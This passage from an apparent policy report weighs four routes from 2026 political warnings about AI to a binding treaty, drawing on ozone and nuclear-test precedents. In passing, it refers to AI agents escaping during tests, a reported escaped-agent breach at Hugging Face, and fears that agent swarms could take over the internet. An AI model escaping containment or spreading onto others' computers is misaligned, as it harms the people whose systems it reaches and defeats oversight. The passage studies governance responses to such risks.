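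Alarm can also divide people by party. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula concluded in 2021 that Republicans had become more sceptical about climate change partly because the news carried so many warnings from Democrats. Opinion on AI could split the same way now that Sanders leads the campaign for a ban and Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats already saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. The split is not yet deep, since 44% of Trump's voters told Public First they wanted a pause and 40% wanted developers to carry on. Support from conservatives such as Hawley and Bannon may do more to prevent a deeper split than further speeches from the left. In Britain the signers come from all the main parties, which gives the campaign some protection against a partisan divide.

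The objection that alarm leads to regulatory capture is strongest against licences and paperwork that apply to everyone. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which would first restrict the few companies able to attempt it.

Campaigners against deepfakes, biased software and job losses worry that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is harming now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

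The public can worry about many AI risks at once, but Parliament and ministers have limited time, and work on a treaty takes time away from problems such as deepfakes. So far, British ministers have mostly given those problems priority over a treaty. City AM reported that in the week ControlAI's campaign passed 100 signers, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was "especially worried" about teenagers using chatbots and ordered a review of gaps in the online safety law.

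## By what steps could acknowledgement lead to a binding agreement?

The politicians' warnings of 2026 could plausibly lead to a binding treaty by four routes. Governments could turn the G20 compact that Andy Burnham wants into a convention. The United States and China could make a deal and let others join it. A group of middle-sized powers could act first, or legislatures could order their governments to negotiate. The routes can overlap, and success on one would help the others.

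| Route | First step | Who must agree | Where it would probably fail | Sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 compact, then a convention | Leaders endorse common principles | All G20 members, in practice | Washington refuses, or the wording is too vague to become law | The compact names a body to draft a convention, and a date |
| US–China deal that others join | A written list of incidents to report | Two presidents, and 67 senators if it is a treaty | Disputes over chips, or neither side can check the other | One government warns the other about an accident at one of its own companies |
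| Middle-sized powers first | Common conditions for selling AI in their markets | Only the members of the group | American tariffs, or developers withhold their models | A developer changes how it tests models so that it can keep selling them |
| National laws | An act that obliges ministers to negotiate and report back | One legislature, and in America usually the president | The bill never gets a vote, or ministers negotiate half-heartedly | Ministers publish their aims with dates |

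### A G20 compact that becomes a convention

The G20, made up of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, has no founding treaty, court or permanent staff. Its leaders' declarations are political promises. But it can ask other bodies to write detailed rules, which members then put into their own law. Burnham has this approach in mind. In his UN speech in September, he recalled how the G20 formed small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis and agreed on principles for each country to carry out, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

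Tax offers a closer example of a G20 promise that became a treaty. In 2013 G20 leaders backed a plan by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. Four years later more than 65 governments, but not the United States, signed a binding convention that carried out part of it.

Conditions for agreement were also better in 2008. Banks had already failed, Washington wanted new rules, and the G20 members had financial regulators to enforce them. Few countries have a regulator for frontier AI. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He takes this as evidence of quiet cooperation. But in those nine years the members agreed on nothing stronger than the non-binding AI Principles of 2019.

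#### What the G20 has already agreed under Trump

On 2 September 2026, ministers from every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a set of American guidelines. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that members were to rely on rules for each sector and avoid creating new regulators for AI. At the meeting, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm. Large-scale loss of control is still hypothetical, so his advice would rule out most of what Burnham wants.

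The G20's published text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), is milder than the news report and contains no explicit instruction to avoid new regulators. Ministers agreed to use existing rules "where appropriate" and to aim new ones at problems that existing law cannot adequately address. An AI agent that escapes during a private test is such a problem, so Britain could present its guardrails as an exception the G20 has already accepted. But the ministers also called for national sovereignty over emerging technologies and for voluntary international cooperation, and Washington will cite those passages against any convention.

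Calling a document a *compact* doesn't guarantee substance either. At the same meeting, the American hosts presented the US Commerce Department's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a short voluntary pledge to train workers.

#### What an American refusal would mean

The G20 works by consensus, so one determined member can normally keep a sentence out of a declaration. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* observed that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none. Developing countries, which have the most to gain from oversight, have the least power to insist on it.

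The other G20 members can go ahead without the United States, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025. The United States boycotted that summit and Argentina left the negotiations just before the end, but the remaining members still adopted a declaration. The White House then accused South Africa of misusing its presidency, according to Mohan (2025), in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*. At the same summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a worldwide AI compact with effective human oversight, so Burnham has at least one large country to approach. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* described Johannesburg as a sign that other governments would take a larger role if the United States pulled back.

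Other countries can agree on a compact without the United States, but it would give nobody authority over a training run in California. It could set conditions for selling models abroad, commit its members to share incident reports, and stay open for a later American government to join. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and South Korea, which hosted the 2024 AI summit, is due to lead the G20 in 2028.

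#### From Miami to Manchester

The United States hosts the G20 leaders in December 2026, and Britain then takes over the presidency. AISI is to publish proposals for standards before that meeting. Andrew Strait, who worked on resilience at AISI until August, said that complete standards would take years to develop, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis.

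British officials expect little from the G20 summit in Miami. It has no separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine is likely to dominate because Trump has invited Russia. The *sherpas*, the officials who negotiate for each leader, will do the detailed work. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, told Politico that their first meetings, in December or January and then in March, usually settle the outline of what leaders will try to agree at a summit. Britain therefore has about four months to persuade others to include more than general principles. A Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

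| When | Event | What would be progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before Miami | AISI publishes its proposals | Tests precise enough for a developer to fail |
| December 2026 | Miami summit, where leaders consider the Carolina Principles | Wording that leaves room for rules on frontier AI |
| January 2027 | The new US Congress meets | A committee hearing on a reintroduced bill |
| 18 February 2027 | The Commons business committee's deadline for Britain's G20 objectives | Named ministers, priorities and milestones |
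| By March 2027 | Sherpas settle the outline for Manchester | A plan for what follows the compact |
| 2027, no date set | The next session of Parliament probably opens | An AI bill in the King's Speech |
| 27–28 November 2027 | Manchester summit | A mandate to draft a convention |

A mandate matters most because the Bletchley Declaration lacked one. The summit dates come from IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

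Non-binding promises have some value. The G7 Research Group scores the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, at 74% for keeping its summit commitments on AI and quantum technology, and the United States at 76%. But the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance often means that governments promised only what they would have done anyway. If every member could easily keep Burnham's compact, that would be a reason to doubt its value.

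### A US–China deal that others join

The United States and China have a dialogue and a planned incident channel, but no published list of the incidents they must report. Agreeing on such a list would be the first step. In the Lords debate on a moratorium, Lord Hunt argued that no country, including the United States and China, wants to lose control of its own military systems (Hansard). Two governments can act on that common interest without trusting each other's intentions.

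The best precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a formal agreement, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history.

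The treaty came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides. In June 1963 they agreed to set up an emergency communications link, and President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Negotiators had tried for years to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow on its territory, so they left out underground tests and finished the treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks that July. It took effect in October, and more than 100 countries soon signed.

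France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The three original members moved their own tests underground and continued the arms race. A treaty banning all tests followed only in 1996 and is still not in force. The 1963 treaty did, however, end most of the fallout.

An AI agreement on this model would ban activities that endanger people abroad and can be detected from outside, and leave the rest for later. Like fallout, escaped AI agents leave traces elsewhere, on other people's computers, as they did at Hugging Face. Without giving up any planned AI models, the United States and China could therefore promise to keep agents with strong hacking skills isolated during tests and to tell each other at once if any escaped.

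Two conditions that existed when the test ban treaty was signed in 1963 are missing today. Scientists could usually tell from fallout and other measurements who had exploded a bomb, but investigators may need weeks to trace a cyberattack, and a government can blame it on criminals. The superpowers had also just been through the Cuban missile crisis, which their leaders believed might have killed hundreds of millions of people. Trump drew no comparable lesson from the Hugging Face breach.

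Other countries may not notice a well-hidden training run, just as they may not notice an underground nuclear test. This route could therefore produce a binding rule on accidents fairly soon but leave the race towards superintelligence unrestricted. It would also need Trump's support. The United States can join a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting consent. A president can make some international agreements faster without the Senate, but the next president can usually leave them quickly.

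### Middle-sized powers act first

The countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration on mandatory tests, including Germany and Canada, could turn it into a treaty open to any other government that accepts the terms. Officials in London have similar ideas. Enikos reported that one senior figure wanted something close to a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for the middle powers.

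Some of these countries would rather work with Washington. At the G7 meeting in June 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an AI coalition led by the United States, and Canada supported the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. That month the American government temporarily barred foreigners, including European allies, from using two of Anthropic's models. The ban gave the middle powers a reason to organise, but it also showed how easily Washington can end their access.

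Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reported that the G7 discussed incident sharing and promised to move from separate national rules towards a common framework. The commitments it described concerned child safety. An agreement on how chatbots talk to children shows that the G7 can coordinate, but it does not address the training of frontier models.

The middle powers have things that developers need. Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea are large markets. The Netherlands also supplies machines used to make AI chips, and South Korea supplies memory for them. These countries could refuse to buy models, or even to sell equipment, unless a developer accepted inspections. Stopping equipment sales would hurt their own companies badly and invite retaliation. The Trump administration has already used tariffs to press the EU to relax its digital rules,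 as The Star reported.

#### How the ozone treaties gained force

In the early 1980s, a group that included Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States pressed for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators. The European Community, whose companies made a large share of CFCs, preferred a looser cap. The two sides had not agreed by March 1985, so the Vienna Convention committed countries mainly to do research and share information.

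Unlike any AI summit so far, the Vienna conference also asked the UN Environment Programme to continue negotiations on binding limits, with the aim of finishing in 1987. Two months later British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments had acted before scientists proved what caused the Antarctic losses. This is a useful answer to people who want proof of danger before they accept any rule on AI.

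Trade measures gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside it, and restrictions on exports and on some products containing CFCs followed. A country that stayed out risked losing customers and supplies. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay.

The protocol also lets its members tighten the cuts for substances it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can vote, and the result binds all of them without another round of ratification. An AI convention would need something similar, because a limit on training compute goes out of date within a few years.

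Trade measures could work for AI too. Chips and paid access to models cross borders, and members could deny both to countries that allowed forbidden training. But the ozone campaign had advantages that AI lacks:

- The United States, the largest producer, wanted the limits. It now opposes binding global rules on AI.
- DuPont, the biggest manufacturer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Frontier AI has no such substitute.
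- Governments could measure tonnes of CFCs, whereas compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.
- CFCs gave no country a decisive military advantage.

If the United States did not join, the middle powers would be imposing trade measures on the biggest AI producer. They would do better to start with a condition that American developers already say they accept, such as access for independent evaluators, than with a ban on superintelligence, which would be much harder to enforce through trade.

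### Laws that order a government to negotiate

A legislature can legally require a government to seek an agreement. The bills by Alex Sobel in Britain and by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in the United States would do this, though the duties they impose differ in strength. Congress did the same in 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act to tell the president to negotiate agreements to protect the ozone layer.

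The order alone did not bring quick results, since the Vienna Convention came eight years later. The same law also required the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate substances that threatened the ozone layer. In 1984 an environmental group sued the agency for failing to act, and the settlement set a timetable for a decision in 1987. American companies then had a reason to want a treaty, because they might face strict rules at home while foreign competitors had none. Judges rarely tell a government how hard to negotiate, but they can enforce a domestic duty with a deadline. The domestic parts of an AI law may therefore do more for an international agreement than an instruction to diplomats.

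#### The calendar in London and Washington

The Commons business committee's plan for British legislation also includes an international convention, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants Britain's G20 objectives to cover access to models, safety assessments, incident reports and high-risk releases. If ministers publish the assessment of treaty options that the committee requested, they will have to say which terms they could accept.

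The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is keeping its inquiry open and will issue separate calls for evidence on particular questions. A call for evidence on a convention would let lawyers and inspectors suggest terms before the Manchester negotiations end. Even a bill introduced at the start of the next session might not become law before the summit. Ministers could act sooner through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which, Business Quarter noted, provides ways to add requirements later.

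In Washington, once Sanders and Casar reintroduce their bill in the new Congress, Democratic committee chairs could give it a hearing, which would put the case for an international ban on the record. Trump would probably veto the bill, so the 2028 presidential election may matter more. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that possible candidates, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, had hurried to publish AI plans.

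#### The requests in Canada and Germany

ControlAI is trying to make the same request in several legislatures. Its Canadian campaign seeks an international prohibition on superintelligence. The German version of its statement calls superintelligence a matter of national security and proposes a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development (ControlAI). The German effort is evidently at an early stage. The statement has one listed supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and its sentence about who should negotiate names Canada instead of Germany, probably because someone copied it from the Canadian campaign.

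In both countries the campaign focuses on negotiations rather than domestic developers. This makes sense because neither country has companies that rival the American leaders, but both belong to the G7 and the G20. Their support would help most if legislators asked for the same terms at the same time. If 30 politicians in each of five countries ask for five different treaties, their governments will have little in common to propose in Manchester.

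### Is any of this fast enough?

The most serious objection to all four routes is the time they take. The Montreal Protocol came 30 months after the Vienna Convention and took effect more than 15 months after that. If the Manchester summit were the equivalent of Vienna and governments moved at the same pace, they would agree on binding limits in May 2030 and apply them from September 2031. Amodei worried that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in the 6 to 12 months after September 2026, a period that ends two months before the leaders meet in Manchester. Even Burnham accepts that waiting for the summit would be too slow.

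Supporters of negotiation can answer that fear sometimes greatly shortens the process. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government at first kept quiet while fallout drifted across Europe. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others, and it took effect in October. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had staff and guidelines, so diplomats did not have to invent a system. AI has no such agency, though the network of testing institutes could prepare definitions and reporting forms now.

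Governments can also take smaller steps before they have a treaty:

- Britain could make incident reports compulsory and share them with partner countries.
- The United States and China could publish what triggers an alert and practise using their channel.
- A government could order its own companies to isolate dangerous tests, and promise to keep the order in place while its rivals do the same, as Kennedy did with atmospheric tests.
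- Countries that sign a treaty can agree to apply parts of it provisionally until they ratify it.

Interim measures of this kind might have limited the Hugging Face breach or helped other countries learn of it sooner. They would do little against a project racing towards superintelligence, and they might reduce the pressure for anything stronger. According to Enikos, some people in the British government envisage standards that the companies would largely police themselves, followed by a formal global agreement. The formal agreement might never come, just as the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 has still not led to a complete ban coming into force. An interim agreement would be safer if it set a date for the next negotiation and named the test results or incidents that would bring that date forward.

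If the danger is as close as Amodei fears, none of these routes will produce a treaty in time. The company running a dangerous project, or the US or Chinese government, would then have to decide whether to stop it, and each government would have to rely on powers it already had.
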